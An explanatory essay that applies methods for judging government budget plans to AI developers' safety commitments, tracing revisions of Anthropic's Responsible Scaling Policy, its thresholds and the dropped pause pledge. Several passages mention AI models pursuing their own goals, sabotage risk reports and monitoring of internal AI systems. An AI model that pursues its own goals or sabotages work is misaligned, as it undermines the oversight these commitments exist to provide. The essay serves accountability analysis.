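The method of measurement also needs to stay the same. Britain's first fiscal rules included a "golden rule" that the government would borrow only to invest. The Institute for Government's *Fiscal rules in the UK since 1997* says that the government broke neither of the original rules in the first ten years, but changed how it assessed the golden rule when it seemed likely to miss it. A reconciliation table that left out changes of method would have shown no problem.

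### Comparing the first version with the outturn

Real-time data analysis measures how far governments carry out their plans. Analysts keep each plan as the government first published it and compare it with the actual results once they are known. They record later versions as separate plans, so a government can't erase an old promise by replacing it.

EU countries have published three-year budget plans every year since 1998. In *How Credible Are Multiannual Budgetary Plans in the EU?*, Moulin and Wierts collected eight rounds of these plans from 13 countries. With three years per plan, that would give 312 observations, but some plans lacked necessary figures, which left 277. Their chart of successive plans shows the date for balancing the budget repeatedly being pushed later.

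Budget analysts grouped the results by how far ahead each government was planning, because promises for next year may deserve a different amount of trust from promises for three years away. *Planning to cheat* (Beetsma, Giuliodori and Wierts, 2009) found that the shortfall was larger for years further ahead. The grouping also reveals backloading, where a plan leaves most of the promised improvement to the later years and so can appear on schedule for its first two.

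Moulin and Wierts also asked how much of each miss came from the government's own spending. Governments usually state targets as a share of GDP, which they don't control. Suppose a government spends 50 out of a GDP of 100 and plans to spend 52 when GDP reaches 110, bringing the share down from 50% to 47.3%. If it spends exactly 52 but GDP reaches only 104, the share is still 50%. The government has kept to its spending plan and completely missed its target. With G for spending, Y for GDP and a prime for the later year, Moulin and Wierts separate the two effects like this:

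G′/Y′ − G/Y = (G′ − G)/Y′ − (G/Y′) × (Y′ − Y)/Y

The first term on the right is the effect of higher spending, and the second is the effect of growth. Calculating both for the plan and for the actual results shows whether spending or growth departed from the plan.

### Splitting up a miss

A delivery ratio is the change achieved divided by the change promised. Suppose a government reports a deficit of 5.0% of GDP and promises to cut it to 2.0% in three years, but the deficit in the third year is 3.8%. The government promised a cut of 3.0 percentage points and delivered 1.2, so its delivery ratio is 1.2 ÷ 3.0, or 0.4.

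An analyst would look for the causes of the missing 1.8 points before concluding that the government didn't try very hard. If we assume that the deficit would have stayed at its starting level with growth as forecast and no government action, the whole cut of 3.0 points had to come from new measures, such as tax increases and spending cuts.

| | Points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Deficit planned for year 3 | 2.0 |
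| Starting figure was wrong | +0.5 |
| Growth was slower than forecast | +0.6 |
| Measures the government didn't take | +0.7 |
| Actual deficit in year 3 | 3.8 |

The starting figure is the easiest part to deal with. Statisticians later found that the deficit had been 5.5% when the government made its plan, so the government started half a point further from its target than anyone knew. Many researchers, including Moulin and Wierts, avoid this problem by comparing changes rather than levels. Measured from the corrected start, the deficit fell by 1.7 points, which raises the delivery ratio to 0.57.

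To measure the effect of growth, the analyst needs an estimate of how strongly the deficit responds to GDP. If GDP was 1.2% below the forecast, and each 1% shortfall adds 0.5 points to the deficit, slower growth added 0.6 points.

The last estimate is for the measures, and it is better to make it directly, by adding up the planned savings from those the government never passed. If the analyst instead assigned the remaining 0.7 points to the measures, any mistake in the first two estimates would look like a broken promise. In this example both methods give 0.7 points, so the government took measures worth 2.3 of the 3.0 points it promised, or 77%.

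Only this last part bears directly on whether the government acted in good faith. The government couldn't have acted on later corrections to the statistics, and it didn't choose the growth rate, but it did decide which measures to take. The analyst should still ask why it left some out. Parliament may have voted them down, or ministers may have postponed a tax increase because the economy was weak.

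The other two parts can become evidence over time. One growth forecast that proves too high may be bad luck, but ten in a row suggest that someone has a reason to prefer high forecasts. In *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, Larch, Malzubris and Busse say that some EU governments used optimism about growth to put off cuts or justify spending more. A government can do this without breaking any specific promise, since the forecast makes the cuts look unnecessary.

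Analysts break down a miss in different ways. In *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, Beetsma, Busse and colleagues divide errors in revenue and spending into "base", "growth" and "denominator" effects. The base effect again comes from a wrong starting point, but there is no separate category for measures that weren't taken. A recipient who wants to judge good faith would still need the list of measures.

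A delivery ratio also differs from a credibility weight because it doesn't account for what would have happened anyway. If the deficit would have fallen by 0.9 points without the plan, the plan contributed only 0.3 of a possible 2.1 points, a share of about 0.14, compared with the delivery ratio of 0.4.

### Independent fiscal institutions

Most of these calculations depend on forecasts and costings, and a government that supplies its own can bias the result. Many countries have therefore set up fiscal councils, public bodies that prepare or check budget forecasts and judge whether the government is following its rules. Britain's is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, the IMF has increasingly argued that such councils help governments keep to their rules and improve forecasts.

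In the worked example, an independent growth forecast might have removed much of the 0.6-point error, but it wouldn't have affected the 0.7 points from measures the government didn't take. The Institute for Government says that governments often meet forward-looking rules only by making implausible assumptions about their own future policy. An outside forecaster can't prevent that by forecasting growth accurately.

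Independent forecasts can also distort policy. The IFS's *The UK's approach to fiscal policy needs a rethink* (2026) argues that so much depends on whether the OBR's central forecast puts the government just inside or just outside its limit that ministers have a reason to adjust policy to suit one number in one year. A danger threshold for an AI model could similarly lead a developer to shape its tests or its model to stay just below the threshold.

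### What carries over to safety commitments

Recipients can copy the first step of real-time analysis unchanged. They should save each framework and list of goals on the day the developer publishes it, and judge delivery against that version. Reconciliation also works well here because it doesn't require numbers. The new version should list every item from the old one as kept, completed, changed or dropped, with a reason for each change. The main loss is the arithmetic check, which lets a budget reader notice when 3 units are missing. Someone comparing two policies has to read both to find a missing sentence.

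A developer's shortfall can also be split by cause, at least roughly. Suppose the developer that promised to raise its monitoring of internal AI systems from 20% to 100% reaches 60%, a delivery ratio of 0.5. Its starting figure may have been wrong because the original count left out some systems. It may have ended up with far more systems than it expected, much as a government may face slower growth than it forecast. Or it may never have installed the monitoring it promised. As with budgets, the last explanation bears most directly on good faith, though a developer has much more control over how many systems it runs than a government has over GDP.

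The comparison with budget plans is weaker when a recipient wants one score for a whole set of promises. Budget analysts can combine deficits from 13 countries because they measure them all as a percentage of GDP. An internal report on data retention and a method of finding jailbreaks have no common unit. If each counts as one goal, a developer that writes the report and abandons the method scores 50%, even though it has done only the easy half. PEFA has a similar difficulty with its own indicators and warns that averaging them is not part of its framework. Reporting each commitment separately is safer.

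Outsiders usually also lack an earlier audit of a developer's monitoring rate or security measures to compare with its latest claim. PEFA's assessors, by contrast, can use a government's unaudited accounts with some confidence if earlier accounts changed little after audit. Outsiders can still follow the PEFA handbook's practice of recording whether an explanation comes from the organisation under review or from the reviewer.

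Repetition is the hardest part of budget analysis to replace when judging AI commitments. Governments produce a budget and actual results every year, so a habit of missing targets soon becomes visible. Anthropic has published dated goals only since February 2026, and OpenAI's promises about Critical models first applied in September 2026. A threshold commitment may produce no result to check if the developer never declares that a model has reached the threshold. Like a rolling target, it then has no date when anyone can say that the developer has failed.

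PEFA's allowance for one bad year in three would be a poor rule for the most serious commitments, even if there were enough years to apply it. A government can make up for overspending the following year, but a developer can't recover a stolen dangerous model by having excellent security for the next two years.

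## How far governments' multi-year plans were kept and believed

On average, EU governments planned to improve their budgets between 1998 and 2007, but their budgets got slightly worse. IMF researchers who studied a different group of European plans found that governments delivered about four-fifths of the improvement they had promised. Judging a new promise by past delivery requires knowing why these results differ so much.

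### What governments delivered

The less favourable figures come from Beetsma, Giuliodori and Wierts's *Budgeting versus implementing fiscal policy in the EU*, the working-paper version of *Planning to cheat*. It compares the plans of 14 countries with the first results each country published. The table shows the average change in the budget balance that governments planned for each of the next three years and the actual change, both in percentage points of GDP. Each row covers only one year, so the last row shows the change from the second year to the third.

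| Year of the plan | Planned change | Actual change | Shortfall | Growth forecast | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.12 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 2.71% | 2.51% |
| Second | +0.24 | −0.11 | 0.35 | 2.82% | 2.45% |
| Third | +0.29 | −0.22 | 0.51 | 2.83% | 2.22% |

Governments promised more for the later years of their plans than for the earlier ones, but did less in those years. The first year of a plan is normally the annual budget, which parliament passes into law. The later years are projections with no clear legal status, and Beetsma and colleagues suggest that governments face few consequences for overpromising in them.

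Most of the shortfall came from spending. For the third year of their plans, governments planned to cut spending by 0.56 points of GDP but cut it by only 0.01. Beetsma and colleagues estimate that optimism about growth also added 0.09 points a year to the shortfall, more than half of the first-year total. On average, governments beat their first-year plans only in 2000 and 2006, when the economy grew much faster than they had forecast.

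An average shortfall doesn't make plans useless, because if every government delivered half a point less than it promised, a reader could subtract half a point. But the results varied far more than that. Going by Beetsma and colleagues' figures, differences between plans account for about 43% of the variation in what governments achieved one year ahead, 17% two years ahead and 10% three years ahead.

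In the same figures, a government that planned one point more improvement than another achieved roughly one point more on average, even in the third year. But results varied so widely around that average that a single three-year plan gave very little guidance about the outcome. After controlling for other influences, Beetsma and colleagues found that governments kept more ambitious plans less well, and that governments with a better record of keeping past plans kept new ones better.

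The more favourable figure comes from *The Design and Implementation of Large Fiscal Adjustment Plans* by Abbas, Hasanov and colleagues, part of an IMF project called *Chipping Away at Public Debt*. They began with 178 plans that EU governments had published between 1991 and 2005, and kept those that aimed to improve the budget balance by more than 1% of GDP over three years. Removing plans that overlapped too much left 66. Because they chose plans by what governments intended, their sample includes governments that tried and failed. Many earlier studies left those governments out because they started from countries whose deficits had fallen.

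On average, these governments planned an improvement of 2.5% of GDP and achieved 2.0%, a delivery ratio of 0.8. They promised to cut non-interest spending by 2.1 points of GDP but cut it by only 0.9. Higher tax revenue made up part of the shortfall. Governments had expected revenue to fall by 0.1 points, but it rose by 0.5, largely because stock and housing markets were booming.

When Abbas and colleagues adjusted for the economic cycle and left out interest payments, the ratio fell to about 0.5. Even that figure probably overstates what the governments achieved, because the standard adjustment doesn't remove the effects of a boom in asset prices.

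The plans from 1994 show that checking only whether a government hit its target can be misleading. Countries that wanted to join the euro had to get their deficits below 3% of GDP by 1997. On average, the 1994 plans started from a deficit of 7.4% and aimed for 2.5% in 1997. The average deficit in 1997 was 2.5%, as planned, but the 1994 deficit turned out to have been 5.5%, not 7.4%. Governments had therefore made only about three-fifths of the cut they had planned, and economic growth was higher than they had forecast.

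Abbas and colleagues also found that governments largely kept promises of specific tax increases, such as a higher rate or the end of a particular exemption. About ten of the plans included such increases. Most of these governments carried them out, and in eight cases more than half of the extra revenue was still coming in three years after the plan ended. Governments may have kept these promises because they had already agreed on them internally, rather than because the promises were written down in detail. A government that can name the tax it will raise has probably already settled the argument in cabinet, while one that promises unspecified spending cuts still has to settle it.

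The two studies cover different plans, which makes their results much easier to reconcile. Beetsma and colleagues included every plan, and many governments in their sample intended to do very little. Abbas and colleagues chose only the large plans, and in more than half of them the government began with a deficit above the EU's 3% limit and was under pressure to reduce it. Their sample also covered the late 1990s, when growth repeatedly exceeded forecasts. The better guide for a recipient is the group of plans that more closely resembles the promise they received.

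The choice of years may also explain why two studies disagree about growth forecasts. Abbas and colleagues found that the forecasts in their 66 plans were not too optimistic on average, and were close to the IMF's own forecasts at the time. Beetsma and colleagues found that the forecasts in the plans they studied were clearly optimistic. They also cite work by the European Commission, which found unbiased growth forecasts in Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria, where independent bodies produce them, and biased forecasts in some, though not all, of the countries where the finance ministry was in charge.

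Gupta, Jalles and colleagues (2017), in *Governments and Promised Fiscal Consolidations*, studied more than 70 attempts to cut deficits in 17 advanced economies, in and beyond Europe, between 1978 and 2015. They found an average shortfall of 0.3% of GDP a year, or 1.1% over a typical attempt lasting about three years. But few governments were close to that average. Those that fell short missed their plans by an average of 2.8% of GDP, and those that beat their plans did so by 1.2%. Finland, Spain, Ireland and Italy had the largest shortfalls. Denmark, Britain, Germany, Canada and Sweden generally delivered more than planned.

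These figures tend to make governments look worse in bad times, because Gupta and colleagues took each promise from the measures a government had announced but measured delivery by the change in its whole budget balance. A recession or a bank rescue, such as Ireland's in 2009, can look like a broken promise. When they repeated the calculation with a balance that excludes the effects of the economic cycle and one-off costs, the order of the countries changed, but the average shortfall was still 0.3%.

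They also found that governments with more debt fell short by less, as did those with large parliamentary majorities. The debt finding suggests that governments deliver more when they have little choice.

Falling short of a plan isn't always bad policy. Schmidt and Sigwalt (2022), in *Fiscal policy orientation in the euro area in real-time*, compared plans and results in 11 countries from 1999 to 2019. On average, governments planned to tighten their budgets when the economy was weak and loosen them when it was strong, which tends to make booms and recessions worse. Their actual policy was closer to neutral. Some of these departures from plan would lower a government's delivery ratio.

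### Meeting a target through the accounts

A government under pressure to keep a promise can also change what the deficit figure includes. For example, it can give a struggling company money as an investment instead of a subsidy. It still has to borrow the money, so its debt rises, but the official deficit may not.

Beetsma and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring the rise in government debt that the deficit didn't explain. For each extra point of GDP by which a government planned to improve its budget, this unexplained debt came out about half a point higher than planned. Some of it may have had legitimate reasons, such as Finland building up assets in its social security funds. But the researchers think that ambitious plans may push governments towards creative accounting. If so, some governments fell even further short of their plans than their deficits suggest.

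### Turning delivery into a credibility weight

To turn the ratio of 0.8 into a credibility weight, a recipient has to allow for what governments would have done without a plan. The table makes this adjustment with the averages from Abbas and colleagues, using the actual improvement in place of the expected one.

| Improvement without the plan (points of GDP) | Calculation | Credibility weight |
|---|---|---|
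| 0 | 2.0 ÷ 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | (2.0 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0) | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | (2.0 − 1.5) ÷ (2.5 − 1.5) | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | (2.0 − 2.0) ÷ (2.5 − 2.0) | 0 |

The first row is almost certainly too generous, because rising tax revenue would have improved many budgets anyway. Choosing among the other rows requires an estimate of what governments would have done without a published plan, which none of these three studies provides. Forecasts made just before a plan came out are a better source for that estimate.

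### What forecasters believed

In the IMF working paper *Trust What You Hear*, End and Hong (2022) compared professional forecasts of government budgets in 41 countries with official targets. They defined the surprise in a new target as the difference between the target and what forecasters expected a month before its announcement. Then they measured how much of that surprise forecasters incorporated into their forecasts.

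When governments announced deficit targets, forecasters on average moved their own forecasts about 10% of the way to the target at once, and eventually less than half of the way. For example, if they expected a deficit of 4% of GDP next year and the government announced a target of 3%, they would lower their forecast to 3.9% at once and would never go as low as 3.5%.

This design measures the credibility weight almost directly. It uses the earlier forecast as the result without the promise, the target as the promised result, and the new forecast as the expected result. This gives a weight of about 0.1 at first and below 0.5 later. Both figures need careful reading, for different reasons.

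The 10% covers only the new part of a target. If forecasters have already accepted an earlier version of the plan, or have read about it in the newspapers, their forecasts reflect it before the announcement. So the figure doesn't mean that they believe only a tenth of what governments say. It may also be low because forecasters revise slowly. End and Hong cite other research in which forecasters are slow to absorb news of any kind.

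The later figure has the opposite problem, because it includes forecasters' responses to events after the promise. As the months pass, they see whether parliament has passed the measures and how much tax is coming in. They might have moved less towards the target if they had known only about the promise.

End and Hong also asked whether forecasters doubted that governments would carry out their policies or only disagreed with their economic forecasts. Disagreement about growth mattered less than End and Hong had expected from earlier research on optimistic official forecasts, which leaves doubt about whether the policies would be carried out as a large part of the explanation. Forecasters also trusted a government less after it had overshot or weakened its targets.

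A weight below 0.5 and a delivery ratio of 0.8 can both be accurate for the same plan, as the third row of the table above shows. The low weight therefore doesn't show that forecasters were too cynical.

### What lenders and voters did

Lenders have money at stake, so the interest rates they demand could in principle be better evidence than forecasts of whether a government's plan is believed. End and Hong compared the quarter of countries where forecasters moved furthest towards new targets with the quarter where they moved least. The first group paid about 0.7 percentage points less interest on ten-year bonds. Its borrowing costs also fell after new targets were announced, while the other group's barely changed.

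These results can't be turned into a credibility weight. That would require knowing the interest rate lenders would charge if they fully believed the plan, and nobody observes that rate. Interest rates also depend on inflation, growth and the central bank. Countries whose plans convince forecasters may have lower borrowing costs for other reasons, such as a long history of repaying their debts.

Gupta and colleagues found that after governments broke their promises, the interest rate on their five-year bonds rose compared with Germany's. The rise was larger and lasted longer in recessions. The researchers allowed for the state of the economy, but bad news can both weaken a budget and worry lenders, and its effect would still be hard to separate from that of the broken promise.

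Voters reacted much less. Governments that fell short became slightly less popular, but the effect was statistically weak. Whether a politician keeps a plan or abandons it to please voters therefore seems to make little difference to their popularity.

One reason for the weak reaction may be that voters seldom hear how last year's plan turned out. The Netherlands has held an accountability day every May since 2000, when parliament compares the previous year's budget with the results. Beetsma and colleagues found no sign of a similar day in other OECD countries, and said even the Dutch one got little media attention. In 2008 the finance minister complained in his accountability day speech that the debate had become too technical.

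### Whether stronger rules improve delivery

Abbas and colleagues found that governments with stricter national fiscal rules delivered more of their plans. In Beetsma and colleagues' simple country averages, this pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance, and countries with stricter rules planned smaller budget improvements. One explanation is that governments with weak rules run up large deficits and then have to make ambitious plans to reduce them.

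After allowing for each country's starting position and several other influences, Beetsma and colleagues found a clear link between stronger rules and smaller shortfalls. Moving from the weakest rules, in Greece, to the strongest, in Britain, was associated with a shortfall smaller by 1.12 percentage points of GDP. This estimate is more than seven times the average first-year shortfall and comes from only 14 countries, so its direction deserves more trust than its size.

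The link may not mean that rules make governments keep their plans. A country whose voters hate public debt may adopt strict rules and also stick to its budgets, as it would have done without the rules. Beetsma and colleagues treat the rules as given because they hardly changed during the period, but voters' attitudes to debt may hardly have changed either, so this doesn't rule out the alternative. The researchers also estimated the effect from changes in the rules within each country, and found it to be the same size but less certain.

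Abbas and colleagues found that the EU's own limits on debt and deficits, which apply to careful and careless governments alike, made little difference to whether governments kept to their plans. This is consistent with national rules being mainly a sign of a disciplined government, though it is only a partial test.

Bad design of the EU's rules could also explain this. The rules required governments to publish a path towards a balanced budget, but set no penalty for leaving it as long as deficits weren't excessive. Similarly, 30 of 60 national rules set no consequence in advance for breaking them, according to European Commission data that Beetsma and colleagues cite.

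End and Hong accept that governments probably don't adopt rules at random. They say recent studies have made progress on this problem with instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding something that affects a government's budget only by leading it to adopt a rule. The evidence here suggests that strict rules are a reasonable sign that a government will keep its plans, but it is only weak evidence that the rules are the reason.

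How much the cause of the link between having a rule and keeping a plan matters depends on what the recipient has to decide. A lender who only wants to predict whether a government will keep its plan can use the link whatever its cause, but a parliament that wants to force a rule on a reluctant finance minister needs the rule itself to make the government keep its plan.

### Britain's fuel duty

Britain had the strictest fiscal rules of the 14 countries Beetsma and colleagues studied, and in Gupta and colleagues' data it usually delivered more than it had planned. But it also has a tax plan that hardly anyone expects it to carry out.

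Fuel duty is a tax on each litre of petrol and diesel. According to a UK Parliament committee document, the government abandoned automatic above-inflation rises in 1999, and official forecasts then assumed that the duty would rise with inflation. In 2009 the government announced that the duty would rise by 2p a litre that September and then by 1p a litre above inflation each year until 2013. In 2011 the next government cancelled the remaining above-inflation rises and cut the duty, and no government has raised the main rate since.

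Governments have nevertheless kept planning to raise the duty. Parliament requires the OBR to assume in its forecasts that the government will do what it says. As long as the government says that duty will rise with inflation, the forecast includes the extra revenue. The chancellor can then cancel this year's rise and leave next year's in the plan, much like a government with a rolling deficit target.

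In *Fuel duty rates and policy risks to our forecast*, written with data from 2016, the OBR pointed out that governments had changed their fuel-duty policy at most Budgets and Autumn Statements since 2010. It listed further changes as a risk to its forecast, which was the most the law allowed it to do.

In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil prices, the government cut the duty by 5p a litre for 12 months. The table lists later announcements about the cut, as reported in the government's *Fuel duty rates*, V8 Register's *Fuel duty freeze ends and annual RPI increases* (2025), the RAC Foundation's *Fuel duty rise postponed* (2026) and Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026).

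| Announced | Plan for the 5p cut |
|---|---|
| 2022 | It ends after 12 months |
| Later, in three steps | It ends in March 2026 |
| November 2025 | It ends in stages: 1p in September 2026, 2p in December 2026 and 2p in March 2027 |
| May 2026 | The September rise is postponed, and the full cut stays until the end of December 2026 |
| October 2026 | The January rise is dropped, and the cut stays until July 2027 |

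In March 2026 a Treasury minister repeated the November schedule in a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Fuels* (2026). The government postponed the first step less than two months later.

In November 2025 the OBR put the total cost of fuel-duty freezes between 2010-11 and 2026-27 at £120 billion, as Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) reported. The government has since postponed the rise twice more.

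People close to the process stopped believing in the fuel duty rises long ago. In November 2022 the official forecast included an increase of 23%, or 12p a litre, for the following March. Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, called this an "assumption" and said it was "not government policy", although his own forecasts relied on it. A former cabinet minister told PoliticsHome, "Not gonna happen." Maddock-Jones reported in *Government debt reduction forecasts include inflation-linked fuel duty rises despite 13-year freeze* that economists had warned MPs about a debt forecast that depended on such unlikely rises. ConservativeHome quoted the OBR as writing, after a later Budget, that "these policies have rarely been implemented".

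Since 2011, giving no weight to the British government's plans for fuel duty would have predicted the main rate better than the official forecast did. Someone who trusted those plans because of Britain's good general record would have been wrong every time. The overall deficit depends on hundreds of decisions, so a government can keep it on course while repeatedly giving way on a tax that drivers notice whenever they fill up.

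Governments had some good reasons to delay. The 2022 cut followed a sudden jump in oil prices, and the May 2026 postponement came during a conflict with Iran that had caused another. But the November 2025 announcement is harder to defend. The government's own *Fuel duty rates* reports that pump prices had by then fallen to their lowest since 2021, so the original reason for the cut had largely gone. The government still kept the full cut for another five months and left the rises for later.

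Disbelief also causes problems. After the October 2026 Budget, the head of a refrigerated-van company told Business Motoring that fleet operators needed long-term certainty about what they would pay. They can't get it from a published schedule they have learned to ignore. If a chancellor ever does go through with a rise, many of them will probably be unprepared.

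## Comparing versions of a safety framework

Versions of a safety framework are harder to compare than fuel-duty announcements, which each contain a date and a number of pence. A framework is mostly prose, and a developer can weaken it by editing a footnote. Readers who rely on the developer's summary of a new version will miss some of the edits, so they need to compare the texts directly, using the same method each time.

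### How to compare two versions

1. Save the full text of both versions, not just the announcements.
2. Match the provisions by subject, because section numbers change. If a provision seems to have vanished, look for it in the developer's other documents, where it may have a weaker status.
3. Mark each provision as added, strengthened, reworded, weakened or removed.
4. Write down whether the developer gave a reason, when it gave it, and which decision was near, such as a model launch or a test result close to a threshold.

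The third step is easier if the reader imagines what a company could do under each text. The new provision is weaker if it allows conduct that would have broken the old one, and stronger if it rules out conduct that the old one allowed. If it does neither, the developer has only reworded the provision. If it does both, the reader can split the provision into parts and mark each part separately.

When Anthropic moved from testing every three months to testing every six, the provision became weaker, whatever the reason for the change, because a company that tests every five months would break the first rule but meet the second. Raising the danger threshold that triggers safeguards likewise weakens a commitment, even if the safeguards themselves stay the same.

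Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because the removal of one important promise can outweigh ten small additions.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on the comparison by Williams and Freund. It leaves out smaller changes.

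| Version | Added or strengthened | Weakened or removed | Reworded, or direction unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three; fixed safety margin in tests; automatic upgrade of safeguards for models that can replicate on their own | Safeguards defined by results, not by lists of measures |
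| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping states with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction | Promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports, dated goals, a sabotage category | Pause pledge; Anthropic's own commitment to stop state-backed thieves; nuclear and radiological risks | |
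| 3.1, April 2026 | | | AI research threshold; freedom to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction | Fully unredacted reports for at least 200 staff, no longer for everyone with regular clearance | AI research threshold |

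Anthropic's summaries are a useful start, but they leave things out. On its public page, Anthropic says that version 2.1 adopted a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Anthropic discloses only in the document's change log that it also dropped an older, more specific promise.

The page also links to redlines, which are copies with every edit marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two versions that changed most. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read. A reconciliation table like the ones budget analysts use would work better, but Anthropic didn't publish one. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to record differences between versions in the change log, yet the entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post. Anthropic has done better since then. The contents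 page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a separate section on policy changes since the previous report.

Version 2.0 came with an unusually frank list of lapses. Besides the late round of tests, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced some of the tests its policy specified without first changing the policy, which the old wording could be read as requiring. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully more dangerous.

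In the same update, Anthropic relaxed several of the rules it had broken. It doubled the interval between tests, stopped specifying the tests in advance and dropped the fixed margin. It said that rushing had made its testing worse, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate such a margin with confidence. These reasons are sensible, and Anthropic let readers notice the pattern by disclosing its failures. But a rule puts little pressure on a developer that rewrites it after breaking it. SaferAI, whose scores appear earlier, lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after this revision, mainly because Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with vaguer ones.

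### The promise to define the next level in advance

Early versions of Anthropic's framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that was dangerous enough moved up a level and needed stronger protection. Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it wouldn't have to decide what counted as too dangerous while a finished model was waiting for release.

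In March 2025 Anthropic dropped the promise, saying that dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into neat groups and that keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity". Less than two months later, on May 22, it released its first model under the third level of protection, ASL-3. The old promise would have required the tests for the fourth level by then.

The version that dropped Anthropic's promise to settle the details early did name several capabilities that would need stronger protection than ASL-3. But as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic never clearly defined the fourth level's safeguards. Version 3.0 then stopped using the levels for future models, on the grounds that a list of controls written years ahead is "overly rigid". In three steps, Anthropic had replaced its promise with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety when the time comes.

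The May 2025 revision is smaller and harder to defend. Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The earlier version had exempted only insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting past a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few able employees.

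That may be right, but Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has since said that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. Both explanations can be true, but they lead a recipient to different conclusions. Anthropic corrected an error if the protection was unnecessary, but it changed the standard to fit the release date if the protection was impossible by then.

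### One threshold in six stages

Just as budget analysts follow one year's spending through several budgets, a reader can follow Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research through several versions:

- In October 2024 Anthropic introduced it.
- In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically speed up progress.
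- In February 2026 it removed the lower threshold and kept a version of the upper one.
- In April 2026 it clarified that AI capabilities had to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough.
- In July 2026 it added that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.
- In November 2026 it declared the threshold met.

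Crossing the lower threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish an "affirmative case", an argument that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing their own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model hadn't crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the obligation.

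Anthropic had not simply been waiting for a chance to drop its commitment, though. Because judging whether a model had crossed the threshold had become so subjective, it had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable future models either way, and it published one that same day. Anthropic no longer had to show that the risk was under control, but it still had to describe it.

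The timing of the July edit also matters. According to Zinner, METR reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's August report and calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the edit, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Anthropic didn't stay below the threshold for long after the edit. Anyone comparing versions should record an edit made this close to a threshold, even if the new definition is better.

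### The pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, so the company would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer includes that pledge.

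Karnofsky's defence begins with the policy's text, which had always let Anthropic revise the policy and loosen key commitments if rivals didn't follow similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause. But he saw the first version as only a first attempt, and says he would have argued for a much less ambitious one if he had known people would treat any loosening as dishonourable.

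Karnofsky's main argument is that the pledge created enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next set of thresholds within two years. Those thresholds required security against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thinks nobody could achieve that quickly without stopping development, perhaps for years. Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have done the company great damage. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to the pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

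He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping novices make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a randomised trial and much other work, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. A developer could spend years unable to show either. He expects that if it paused during that time, rivals would carry on and the public would conclude that it had raised a false alarm.

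The best-developed reply is thezvi's April 2026 review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the pledge, but argues that people had relied on the pledge when making important decisions and that Anthropic had benefited from this. On this view, a developer that abandons a promise loses trust even if the promise was a mistake and the reasons for abandoning it are good. The damage here includes making it harder for developers and governments to coordinate later, since they now have less reason to believe one another.

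thezvi's follow-up, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any of it at any time. It also passes on a sharp objection to the argument about pressure. If a company can't trust itself to measure capabilities honestly when the answer might force it to stop, that is a reason to doubt its other judgements about safety as well.

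The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Karnofsky is correct that the text allowed Anthropic to revise the policy. This rebuts the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but not the charge that people relied on the pledge. An engineer who took a job there because of the pledge hadn't misread it, since Anthropic put the word "commitment" in the first sentence and the exception in a footnote. When Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy in October 2024, it also said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy" models without adequate safeguards.

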